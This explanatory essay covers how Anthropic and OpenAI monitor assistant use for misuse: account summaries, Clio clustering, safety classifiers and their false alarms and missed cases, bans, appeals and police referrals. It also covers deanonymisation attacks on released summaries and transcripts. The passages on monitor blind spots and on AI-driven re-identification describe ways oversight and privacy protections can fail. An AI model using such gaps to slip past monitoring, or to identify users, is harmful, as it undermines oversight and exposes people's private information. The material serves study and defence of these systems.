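Anthropic's safety staff may open conversations that appear to break the rules, but they have time to read only a tiny share of them. Summaries help the staff choose which to open. They use hierarchical summarisation to examine one account closely, and Clio to find patterns across many accounts.

### Condensing an account into one report

Sumers and colleagues developed hierarchical summarisation to monitor people who had Claude operate a computer for them. A model first reads a single interaction, which includes everything Claude received, including images, and Claude's reply. It then writes a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted, how the interaction affected the outside world, and details such as the languages used.

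A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from the same account, and writes a report on how the account uses Claude. The original interactions would be too long to read together. Three hundred interactions of 100,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens, more than a model can process at once. If each summary has 400 tokens, the 300 summaries come to 120,000 tokens, slightly more than one of the original interactions.

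In the account report, the model breaks down the activity by type, analyses possible harms and cites interactions that illustrate its conclusions. It also assigns a harm tier, which Anthropic uses to decide which accounts a person should review. The prompt defines the tiers and gives examples of harmful behaviour for each.

Suppose a click farm's account has 300 interactions, and in each one Claude opens a web page, clicks an advertisement and closes the page. A model that reads all 300 summaries can detect that the user has Claude click advertisements on dozens of unrelated sites but never check whether a page works, as someone testing a website would. It can then put the account in a high tier, even though each interaction alone would belong in the lowest. This works only if the summaries include enough detail. If they mention only "a button" on "a website", the model cannot identify the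 buttons as advertisements.

Other kinds of fraud also consist of harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps whose operators used Claude to keep up conversations as thousands of invented people. Most of those messages would probably have looked like ordinary flirting if read alone.

The summarising model can also flag harms that nobody listed in its prompt, as it did when users tried to buy precursors and components for explosives. Its general training presumably covered what such materials are for, so it did not need an example. However, an instruction to flag anything plainly harmful does not define "plainly harmful", so the model may apply it differently from one account to the next. The explosives case shows that the model can catch an unlisted harm, but nobody knows how many it has missed.

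By August 2025, Anthropic staff were also using the method to look for harmful hacking, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

### What the reviewer reads

A reviewer starts with the account report. If they agree that it points to rule-breaking, they open the interactions the model cited, along with a random sample of the account's other interactions.

The random sample matters because the model chose the cited interactions to support its own conclusion. Suppose it reports advertising spam and cites five posts on an online marketplace. If most of a random sample of 20 interactions are similar posts, the account probably belongs to a spammer. If none are, the user may just have been selling some furniture. The sample could still miss occasional spam. If a tenth of the account's interactions were spam, the chance that 20 random ones included none would be

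0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Sumers and colleagues found the account reports highly reliable. They also compared the model's harm tiers with the reviewers' conclusions, measuring precision (the share of flagged accounts that broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking accounts that the system flagged). They then revised the prompt to improve the results.

This procedure is better suited to measuring precision than recall. Reviewers read an account's interactions only when its report suggested a violation, so if a report made a guilty account look innocent, nobody would have read the interactions and found the mistake. Anthropic could estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of accounts with clean reports, but its staff would then read the conversations of many people who had done nothing wrong.

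The same gap makes the first results hard to interpret. Apart from activity by people known to be testing Anthropic's defences, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Computer use was new and still clumsy, so there may have been little serious misuse to find, but the monitoring may also have missed some.

### Patterns across many accounts

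A report on one account reveals little about an operation that uses hundreds of accounts. Clio compares conversations across accounts, and Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which a suspicious cluster of conversations led Anthropic to remove accounts.

One case involved the 2024 spam network, whose accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids such content but generally does not remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also flagged heavy traffic from several accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

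Staff had to check each of these leads, because innocent people can also send nearly identical requests. If a lecturer sets 200 students the same essay, their accounts may look as coordinated as a spammer's. Tamkin and colleagues chose these cases to show what Clio can do, and they do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless. So the cases are good evidence that Clio can find coordinated abuse, but we can learn little from them about how often its leads are right.

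Staff also use Clio when they do not know what to look for. In the months before the 2024 US elections, they ran it on conversations about politics and voting. Most clusters were benign, such as explanations of how the political system works. When a cluster looked suspicious, staff often ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and removed accounts if necessary. They had worried about disinformation and impersonation of candidates, but most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules also forbid.

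Coordinated operations have since become much larger. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a campaign to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers. It attributes the campaign with high confidence to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, the traffic moved to another group.

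Anthropic therefore tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against the whole network. It does this with account metadata and purpose-built classifiers, so summaries are only one of its tools. Leads also come from intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*.

Reviewers can sometimes uncover a whole network by looking closely at one account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which activity on a single banned account revealed a wider influence operation. Companies therefore have reason to use both approaches.

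### Checking the classifiers with Clio

Clio can also show where other safeguards go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. They used Clio to group the conversations into clusters, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

The correlation between clusters' concern scores and their flag rates was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Concern scores therefore account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The two methods broadly agreed, but they disagreed often enough to be worth comparing.

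Clusters with many flags and low concern scores pointed to false alarms. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with job applications and CVs, possibly because a CV contains a lot of personal information and Anthropic forbids using Claude to track or target people. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networks, a cluster about choosing profile pictures, and conversations about Dungeons & Dragons. They evidently flagged the game conversations because lists of a creature's weapons, attacks and damage scores resemble descriptions of real violence.

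The opposite pattern suggested missed violations. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", and only 31% in one titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

The 69% figure for the second cluster does not measure the share of violations that the classifiers missed. A title describes a cluster as a whole, and some conversations about sensitive themes may have been within the rules. The comparison also treats Claude's concern scores as correct, although Claude can misjudge fiction too. Claude may also refuse a forbidden request that a classifier misses.

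A low flag rate for single conversations can still expose repeat offenders. If each forbidden conversation had a 31% chance of a flag, independently of the others, the chance that an account with five of them would receive at least one flag would be

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

The real figure is probably lower, because the same person's conversations tend to be similar, so a classifier that misses one is more likely to miss the next.

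### Why most flags can be wrong

False alarms matter because innocent users greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million accounts belong to people planning serious harm, and that a monitoring system flags 95% of those accounts and 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning serious harm | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
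| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The system finds nearly all the dangerous accounts, but only 95 of its roughly 10,100 flags are correct. If the company automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban about 105 innocent users for each dangerous one. Anthropic says human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. In this example, they would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

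Making the system more sensitive would hardly help. If it caught all 100 dangerous accounts, about 1% of its flags would be correct, almost the same as before. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to nearly 9%. Discovering that a classifier confuses a game with real violence can therefore be more useful than catching a few more offenders, and it also spares innocent players from having their conversations read.

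Account reports can also reduce this exposure. Suppose reviewers could dismiss 95% of the false alarms from the report alone, without dismissing any dangerous accounts. They would then open the conversations of about 500 innocent users instead of 9,999. A stranger would still read a summary of what the other 9,500 do with the assistant, but that is much less intrusive than reading their conversations.

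Flags are more reliable when the offence is common. If 10,000 of the million accounts were sending spam, the same system would flag 9,500 of them and 9,900 accounts that weren't, so almost half of the flags would be correct. Flags are least reliable for rare, serious offences such as planning an attack, where a false accusation also does the most damage.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

Some safeguards take effect before a person reviews the case. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions that change how Claude responds. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering at all. A user affected by a mistake at this stage loses an answer, rather than the account they would lose through a mistaken ban.

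Anthropic can also warn users, or suspend or close their accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on the amount of rule-breaking across their whole account, so a business could get a warning because of what some of its own customers typed.

Bans are very common. The table compares the figures Anthropic published in January 2026 with those it published in July 2026. The last row is calculated from them.

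| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day. Spending one minute on each would take about 130 full-time reviewers, so software very probably makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's promise not to act automatically on a Clio cluster alone does not cover its other systems. The number of bans doesn't measure harmful use of Claude, because the company also bans people for other reasons, such as opening an account from a country it does not serve.

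The 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed on appeal amount to about 0.4% of all bans in the period. This is not the error rate, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, a proportion that barely changed between the two periods. Many who didn't appeal probably ran automated accounts and had no case to make, but some may have been innocent people who gave up or moved to another assistant.

The rise in successful appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake as the number of bans grew eightfold, or it may have become more willing to reverse its decisions. It could help outsiders distinguish between these explanations by publishing the reasons for the bans it overturned.

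To appeal, a banned user logs in and fills out a form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews the case. The same team enforces the rules, so the review is not independent. Most banned consumers can still export their data, which may help them show that a conversation was harmless, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic suspends an organisation for unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review.

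OpenAI also bans users, considers appeals, and may close a banned person's other accounts. In October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if someone appeared fixated on violence. If this happens repeatedly, the company may temporarily pause the account.

### Reports to the police

A company can also report a user to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI decides whether to do so. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They pass potentially serious cases on for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

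A case from Canada shows how much depends on that threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account while scanning for misuse, including possible violence. Reviewers banned the account but found no credible and imminent planning, and they did not contact the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

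The software had flagged the right account, and a person had reviewed it. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user to the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and they would have referred this account under the new criteria. After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI also discovered that she had used a second account, so the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

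Reviewers in 2025 did not know which of the violent conversations they read would be followed by a killing, so the case does not make a lower threshold obviously right. Most people who write about violence never commit any, so a lower threshold means more reports about people who are angry, ill or writing fiction. An unexpected police visit can frighten or endanger them, and an appeal cannot undo that harm.

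Police can check facts that a reviewer cannot. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude in September 2026 that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. Court records list a felony charge under a law against threats of mass shootings or terrorism. According to the sheriff, she later said that she used AI like a "diary". Anthropic's reviewers had only her words, which can be too little to tell a diary entry from a plan.

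OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company did not break the figure down by outcome, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the people it referred were dangerous. It plans to publish its first report on this work, with data and anonymised examples, in early 2027.

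## How summaries misdescribe what users did

A summary can be false even if it identifies nobody. Suppose Priya asks for an email about her shorter working hours, and the summarising model writes that the user wanted to announce the closure of a dental practice. Clio's model auditor would probably approve this summary, because it checks only whether text identifies someone. Researchers who relied on such summaries would misunderstand how people use Claude, and safety staff could suspect the wrong person.

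### Comparing summaries with real conversations

For the 2024 paper, Tamkin and colleagues had reviewers read 200 real conversations and judge whether Claude's summary of each "accurately reflects the exchange". The reviewers accepted 96% of the summaries. Reviewers also checked the names of clusters at the lowest level and higher in the hierarchy. Half of the conversations and nearly half of the clusters came from material that Anthropic's safety software had flagged.

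| What reviewers judged accurate | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of single conversations | 93% | 98% |
| Names of clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Names of higher-level clusters | 95% | 99% |

The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as a stock analysis request placed in a cluster about business case studies.

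The 93% figure comes from only 100 conversations, so the true error rate for ordinary summaries could plausibly lie anywhere between 3% and 14%. Errors at different stages also add up. If they were independent, the share of ordinary conversations with an accurate summary, in a suitable cluster, under an accurate name would be

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89

That leaves about one conversation in nine with something wrong. The estimate is rough because a summary that omits one of the user's requests may still end up in a sensible cluster.

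Most of the faulty summaries came from long conversations about several topics. The model left out some requests but typically kept any harmful ones. Suppose a user asks about lasagne, a noisy boiler, a birthday poem and how to pick a lock. A summary that mentions only the lock contains nothing false, but it describes the conversation poorly. This pattern may also explain why summaries of flagged conversations did better, since reviewers would most have expected to see the harmful request.

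Sampling individual replies overrepresents long conversations. To compare languages, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's replies and then kept one copy of each conversation, so a conversation with 20 replies was up to 20 times as likely to be included as one with a single reply. For their main study of usage, they sampled whole conversations, so length did not affect the chance of being included.

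### Recovering known topics

Checking each stage separately can miss errors that build up from one stage to the next, so Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio from end to end. Claude wrote 19,476 ordinary conversations on 20 known topics and 19,488 concerning ones on 18 topics, such as making illegal drugs. Both sets covered 15 languages equally. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without knowing their topics, then matched each cluster to the best-fitting topic on the list.

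Clio placed 94% of the ordinary conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. Accuracy fell to 84% for the concerning conversations. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude's reluctance to handle harmful material made both the test conversations and the summaries worse. Some topics also overlapped, so some of the 16% counted as errors are debatable. A conversation claiming that vaccines contain microchips could belong under either fringe conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific health advice.

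The test was easier than real use in two ways. Claude wrote each conversation to fit one topic, so it barely tested the main weakness that reviewers had found in real conversations. Claude models were also reading text written by a Claude model, whereas real users are sarcastic, use slang and refer to recent news, all of which Tamkin and colleagues list as things a summariser may misunderstand. The language results have the same limitation, because Claude may find its own Armenian easier to read than what Armenian speakers write.

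Clio also had the list of correct topics when it made the final match. When it had to create its own categories, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". It placed most requests for advice on academic cheating in sensible categories. But the second largest of these was "conduct unethical scientific research or falsify results", so a student who wanted to copy an essay could appear in the results as someone committing scientific fraud.

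### Accurate enough to judge harm

Sumers and colleagues had safety staff compare summaries of single computer-use interactions with the originals, which came from real use and Anthropic's own attack tests. Staff rated whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete, answering "yes", "mostly", "partially" or "no". Counting "yes" and "mostly" as good enough for judging harm, 96% of the summaries were accurate and 98% were complete. The share of flawless summaries was probably lower, since "mostly" allows for minor faults.

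At these rates, a report on an account with 300 interactions would draw on about 12 summaries that were too inaccurate and 6 that were too incomplete. These errors hardly matter if the report describes a click farm that behaves the same way in hundreds of interactions, but if the suspicion rests on two or three interactions, a single invented detail could be the reason for it. Account reports are also harder to check than the summaries they draw on, because they contain inferences about the user's overall behaviour that no single interaction can prove or disprove.

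All these tests used models from 2024. Claude 3 Haiku wrote Clio's summaries, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the clusters, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised computer use. Models have since become much better at this work. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) used the same measures to score human and model summaries of meetings, interviews, screenplays and everyday conversations. The human summaries scored substantially lower than those from the best models, and also lower than those from the weakest small model.

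The current Clio's error rates are therefore probably lower than the 2024 figures. However, Anthropic still relied on the 2024 figure of 3% for misplaced conversations in its 2026 guidance to researchers, and a better model doesn't fix errors caused by badly worded questions.

### Questions that find a fault in every conversation

The 2024 figures for summaries and clusters apply to questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns researchers not to cite them to support judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour, which the paper did not validate.

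The paper did test a different kind of judgement, the concern scores that Anthropic later compared with its safety classifiers. Claude and human reviewers ranked the 200 conversations similarly, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. But half of them had been flagged, so the sample contained a much larger share of extreme cases than ordinary traffic does. Extreme cases are easier to rank.

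Anthropic reports that early results from the Oxford team's 2026 study of emotions and behaviour link warmth from Claude to positive feelings in users. The link may well be real, but Claude rated both the warmth and the feelings from the same conversation, so a cheerful exchange might have raised both ratings even if neither caused the other.

A question can also presuppose its answer. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of a study of users' attitudes to running that requires an answer for every conversation. A user who asks for book recommendations might then be recorded as disliking running, on the grounds that readers prefer to sit still. Similarly, if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault even where it behaved well. If 98% of 250,000 conversations contained no real fault, the study would describe 245,000 trivial or imaginary faults.

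Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first. Shao and colleagues took the second approach in the Stanford study, having the model identify the conversations that contained "friction" (49.7% of them) before asking what caused it. They defined friction as anything that slowed the user down, including a request that needed clarifying, so a conversation with friction did not necessarily go badly.

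Letting the model answer "not applicable" makes the labels more reliable, but readers must then check which conversations a percentage covers. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the conversations they could assess involved consequential or high-stakes tasks. However, 34% of all conversations involved no task with clear stakes and so were left out of that figure, which means the 56% is only about 37% of the total. Anthropic nevertheless announced that people delegated consequential tasks in "over half of Claude conversations".

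### Labels that make ordinary behaviour sound bad

A model can understand a cluster of conversations and still exaggerate when it names and describes them. According to Anthropic, it may use "uncritical sycophancy" for a cluster in which Claude agreed with users, "uncredentialed legal advice" for legal guidance, and "overconfidence" for a correct answer given without hedging.

Summaries misdescribe what users did partly because of Anthropic's instructions. In its published prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to describe harmful topics specifically, and in two of the prompts for building the hierarchy, it adds that names describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Anthropic also tells Claude to assume neither good nor bad faith, but this evidently does not cancel the preference. Another cause is that Claude tends to name some issue whenever it is asked about harm.

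These tendencies reinforce one another. A summary may keep only the most harmful of several requests, the cluster's name may emphasise its most worrying members, and the prompt for the next level favours the more harmful name. Because these mistakes all overstate harm, adding more conversations to a study does not average them out the way it tends to with random mistakes.

This bias is reasonable in a safety run, because missing a dangerous user can do far more harm than spending a few minutes on an innocent one, and staff can open the conversations to check whether the label was fair. In a research run, people see only the label, so Anthropic advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is. But it has published the clusters from the 2026 studies, and a journalist can easily quote an alarming label without reading the guidance.

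### Clusters that change from run to run

Clusters would be unreliable for counting conversations by topic even if every cluster had a fair name. Claude may describe one request as fixing a script and a similar one as debugging code, which can split a topic into several clusters. Smaller topics can also end up combined in one cluster. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, so if a cluster shrinks from 3% to 2% of conversations between spring and summer, the grouping may have changed rather than what people do.

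About a tenth of conversations span several topics, or about 25,000 in a study of 250,000. These also distort the counts, because each goes into only one cluster. Subjects that people raise in passing are probably undercounted most. If users tend to mention back pain halfway through a conversation about work, a study that groups conversations by their main request will undercount back pain.

Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting, with open-ended clusters used only to learn what each category contains. However, the model can still apply fixed categories wrongly. Shao and colleagues checked how evenly their categories divided 10,000 WildChat conversations, using normalised entropy:

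H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

Here K is the number of categories and pᵢ is the share of conversations in category i. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. Four of the main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80, so the model did not give every conversation the same label. But a model that picked labels at random would score close to 1, so the measure cannot show whether the labels were right.

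Shao and colleagues replaced three five-point rating scales with six-point ones to discourage the model from defaulting to the middle score of 3. Six-point scales have no middle score, so the model has to lean one way, though not necessarily the correct way.

### Errors that nobody can see

In a research run, nobody can open a conversation to check a doubtful label. Researchers at Anthropic compensate by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams in the 2026 pilot could not do this, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

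Shao and colleagues practised on the public WildChat conversations. For each of their questions, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels agreed only 56% of the time. The researchers then refined the definitions until agreement on the sampled conversations reached 100%.

This was a useful exercise, because it exposed a great deal of ambiguity before the real study began. The final 100% is weak evidence, though, since the researchers had adjusted the wording to fit those same conversations. Even ten correct answers on fresh conversations would not prove much. A question with an error rate of 26% would still produce them about one time in twenty:

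(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations. As a hypothetical example, asking whether the user is frustrated might give sound answers for people writing stories but wrong ones for programmers who paste in error messages full of words like "failed" and "fatal".

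Anthropic's reviewers could suspect the badly worded question in the Oxford study only because the resulting descriptions looked wrong. If the descriptions had been believable, the reviewers would probably have passed them on, and the error could have ended up in a published paper.

### Checking a sample

*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, shows how researchers can check for errors without reading everything. It examined 42,617 conversations in which people uploaded images to Copilot. A model summarised each conversation in at most 50 words, then used only the summaries to label what the task required, such as reading text in an image or writing code.

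Ye and colleagues compared labels based on the summaries with labels based on the original text for 200 conversations, and the summaries worked about as well. This comparison shows whether a summary has lost information needed for the label, but not whether the model makes the same mistake with both versions. They therefore also compared 200 of the model's labels with human ones and found close agreement.

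Anthropic could do the same for each new question in an outside study. Staff who already have access could read 200 of the 250,000 conversations and give the researchers an error rate without showing them any text. Strangers would then be reading the conversations of 200 people under no suspicion, which is a real loss of privacy. But this would affect fewer than one user in a thousand, and the check would be worth doing before anyone publishes claims about emotions or misconduct.

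A known error rate can also correct a total. Suppose the model detects 95% of the conversations in which users express despair, and wrongly reports despair in 5% of the others. If it reports despair in 6.8% of all conversations, the true share is

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02

where q is the reported share, f is the rate of false reports and s is the share of real cases that the model detects. The uncorrected figure was more than three times too high. For behaviour this rare, however, a check of 200 conversations is too small. It would measure the 5% rate of false reports only to within about three percentage points, which is more than the 2% that the researchers are trying to find.

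Human checkers also make mistakes. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human annotators at judging whether a summary was truthful and covered the essentials, using 522 customer-support cases. GPT-4o agreed with an expert's answers more closely than the annotators did on almost every measure, even though the human result combined three rounds of annotation. A company that checks its summaries by hand therefore needs careful reviewers as well as enough of them.

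Researchers can sometimes check a model's judgement against independently known facts. METR's study depends on Claude's guesses about how long programming tasks would take without AI. According to Anthropic, METR compared such guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. Nobody had to read users' conversations to do this. But the correlation does not show that the estimates of time saved are correct, because guesses that were all twice as long as the real times would correlate perfectly with them.

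### When the mistake is about one person

Correcting a total for the model's errors does not show which conversations it mislabelled. This is acceptable in research, where one mislabelled conversation in 250,000 changes a percentage by 0.0004 points, but when a user is under investigation, that conversation could be the only evidence against them.

Omissions are especially dangerous for an innocent user. Suppose an apprentice locksmith asks about a trade exam, the price of tools and how to open a particular lock. If the summary keeps only the last request, it leaves out the facts that would clear the apprentice. A reviewer can catch invented details by opening the interactions cited in Sumers and colleagues' account reports. The citations help less with omissions, since a model is unlikely to cite a conversation whose importance it has missed. The reviewer is more likely to find the question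 about the trade exam in the random sample of other interactions that staff read before they act against an account.

Research errors can occasionally affect individual users too. If an exaggerated label in a research run made harmless conversations look like misuse, the Safeguards team might start a safety run on the subject, and staff could then read the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

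## Attempts to recover one user's information from released summaries

Once Anthropic publishes a set of clusters, anyone can search them for traces of a particular person. Two groups of researchers tested such searches in 2026, with very different results. A team at Imperial College London examined clusters that Anthropic was about to publish and could not identify any user. *CLIOPATRA* reports an attack on the researchers' own copy of Clio that extracted the diseases of invented patients. Much of the difference comes from what each group allowed the attacker to do.

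### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model describes the attacker that a system has to withstand. In the one it published for Clio in August 2026, Anthropic counts four outcomes as privacy harms:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude, for example by showing that they discussed their bankruptcy with it;
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness;
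- attributing a fact to the members of a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation;
- connecting an organisation to something it has not made public, such as a planned product.

Anthropic assumes an attacker who has all the published clusters and knows how Clio works. The attacker also knows the study's questions, the products it covered, the number of conversations sampled and the length of the sampling period. They can search public sources, use the most capable AI models and spend some money on computing, but the only information they have from Anthropic is what it publishes. Anthropic also considered attackers who plant conversations and concluded they were not a serious risk.

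This attacker is a version of the "motivated intruder" described in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. But the ICO's intruder may go beyond public sources by questioning people who know the target, or even by committing crimes to get the data if they are valuable enough. The ICO's examples include estranged partners, stalkers and researchers who want to demonstrate a weakness. It advises organisations to start with recorded facts, but also to consider what relatives, friends and colleagues may know.

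The ICO also does not count an educated guess about a person as a disclosure, even if it turns out to be right, because identifying someone requires some degree of certainty. This matters for *CLIOPATRA*, in which many of the attacker's correct answers were guesses.

### Three tests of anonymity

Anthropic wants the data it releases to be anonymous, and assesses each release against three criteria from *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The board adopted the draft on 7 July. The public could comment on it until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

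The first criterion, no record isolation, requires that the data contain no combination of attributes unique to one person. A table of users would fail if it had only one row for a 47-year-old dentist in Whitby.

No linkage means that nobody can match the data to information held elsewhere about the same person, the way Sweeney matched the Massachusetts medical records to the voter list.

No inference means that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests and must depend on the released data rather than on general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, someone might infer that Connor likes green from the statement that green is a popular colour, but this does not make the statement data about Connor.

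In harder cases, the EDPB suggests running the anonymisation process twice, once on the original data and once on the same data without one person's records. If both releases support the same conclusion about that person, the conclusion comes from knowledge of people in general. If only the first release supports it, that release has revealed something from the person's own records.

Inference is the most relevant test for Clio, because clusters describe groups and don't contain a row for each person. If a cluster shows that many people with lupus ask about working shorter hours, a reader who knows Priya has lupus might guess that she asked too. The guess would be just as good if her conversation had been left out, so the cluster passes. A description would fail if it mentioned a dentist with lupus only because Priya's conversation was in the cluster.

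A release that fails one test may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further. An attack on a large dataset can count as successful even if it works against only one person, but the attacker must know which person that is. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of a whole workforce, but the attack does not count because they get only one right with any confidence and cannot tell whose it is.

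### What AI models can find in a full transcript

Anthropic has good reason to assume that attackers will use AI. In December 2025, it published transcripts of an AI interviewing 1,250 professionals about their work. A month later, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reported linking 6 of 24 transcripts from scientists to specific published research. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 transcripts and found verified matches for 43 (3.4%).

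Nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the participants' names, so Wen and Li could not measure how many people the search had missed. They therefore built 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people. Models with web search named the right person in up to 48% of them. In a sample of transcripts whose subjects models had identified, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% after names were removed.

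These people had all discussed themselves on a public forum and linked to pages about their work, so they were easier to find than most. It is also much easier to identify someone from a transcript than from a cluster, because a transcript contains one person's long account of their job, whereas a cluster description has two sentences drawn from up to 50 summaries. The results therefore don't measure how often an attacker could identify a Claude user from a cluster, but they do show that a company can no longer rely on searches being too tedious to attempt. The EDPB similarly expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster.

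### Two weeks with the published clusters

Anthropic chose the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies anonymisation by trying to break it, to audit its 2026 release. Anthropic gave the team its threat model, the clusters from the Stanford, Oxford and METR studies, and $1,000 in Claude credits, and offered more credits if needed. The team had two weeks to identify users or find any other violation of the threat model.

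It found neither. It did link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording, but could not connect the project to any identifiable person, small group or organisation.

Anthropic did not redact the cluster, but in later studies it plans to raise its minimum group sizes and change how Claude writes descriptions so that they repeat distinctive wording less often. It also plans to test future releases itself using the team's linking method, and to keep working with outside testers.

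These changes are sensible because the same fault could be more serious with other software. Although wording peculiar to a tool doesn't identify anyone when the tool has a million users, it could reveal a firm if no other firm uses the tool. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely because such a tool would need many unrelated users to meet the minimum, and the studies left out business customers.

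The audit is fairly good evidence that a competent stranger cannot easily identify Claude users from these clusters. It is better evidence than the model auditor's scores, because people with a different set of skills were actively trying to identify users. But the audit lasted only two weeks, and the data will remain public for much longer. Attackers will be able to try again with better models and information that did not exist in August 2026. The ICO warns that a company can almost never retract data after publishing it.

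The Imperial team had the same problem that Wen and Li had with the real interviews. Without known targets in the data, the team couldn't tell whether a failed search meant that the clusters revealed nothing or that it had missed something. Anthropic could make a future audit more informative by including conversations from consenting volunteers. Testers would receive some facts about each volunteer and try to learn the rest, and Anthropic could count how often they succeeded.

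Nor could the team test planted conversations, because the sampling period was over by the time it received the clusters.

### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* tests whether an attacker can recover one user's information from released summaries. The researchers, from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google Research, ran their copy of Clio on 1,000 chats drawn at random from the public WildChat collection. They added the 100 synthetic medical messages from their extraction test as targets and repeated the attack for each one. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the person in the conversation, and tried to identify the person's disease from a list of possibilities.

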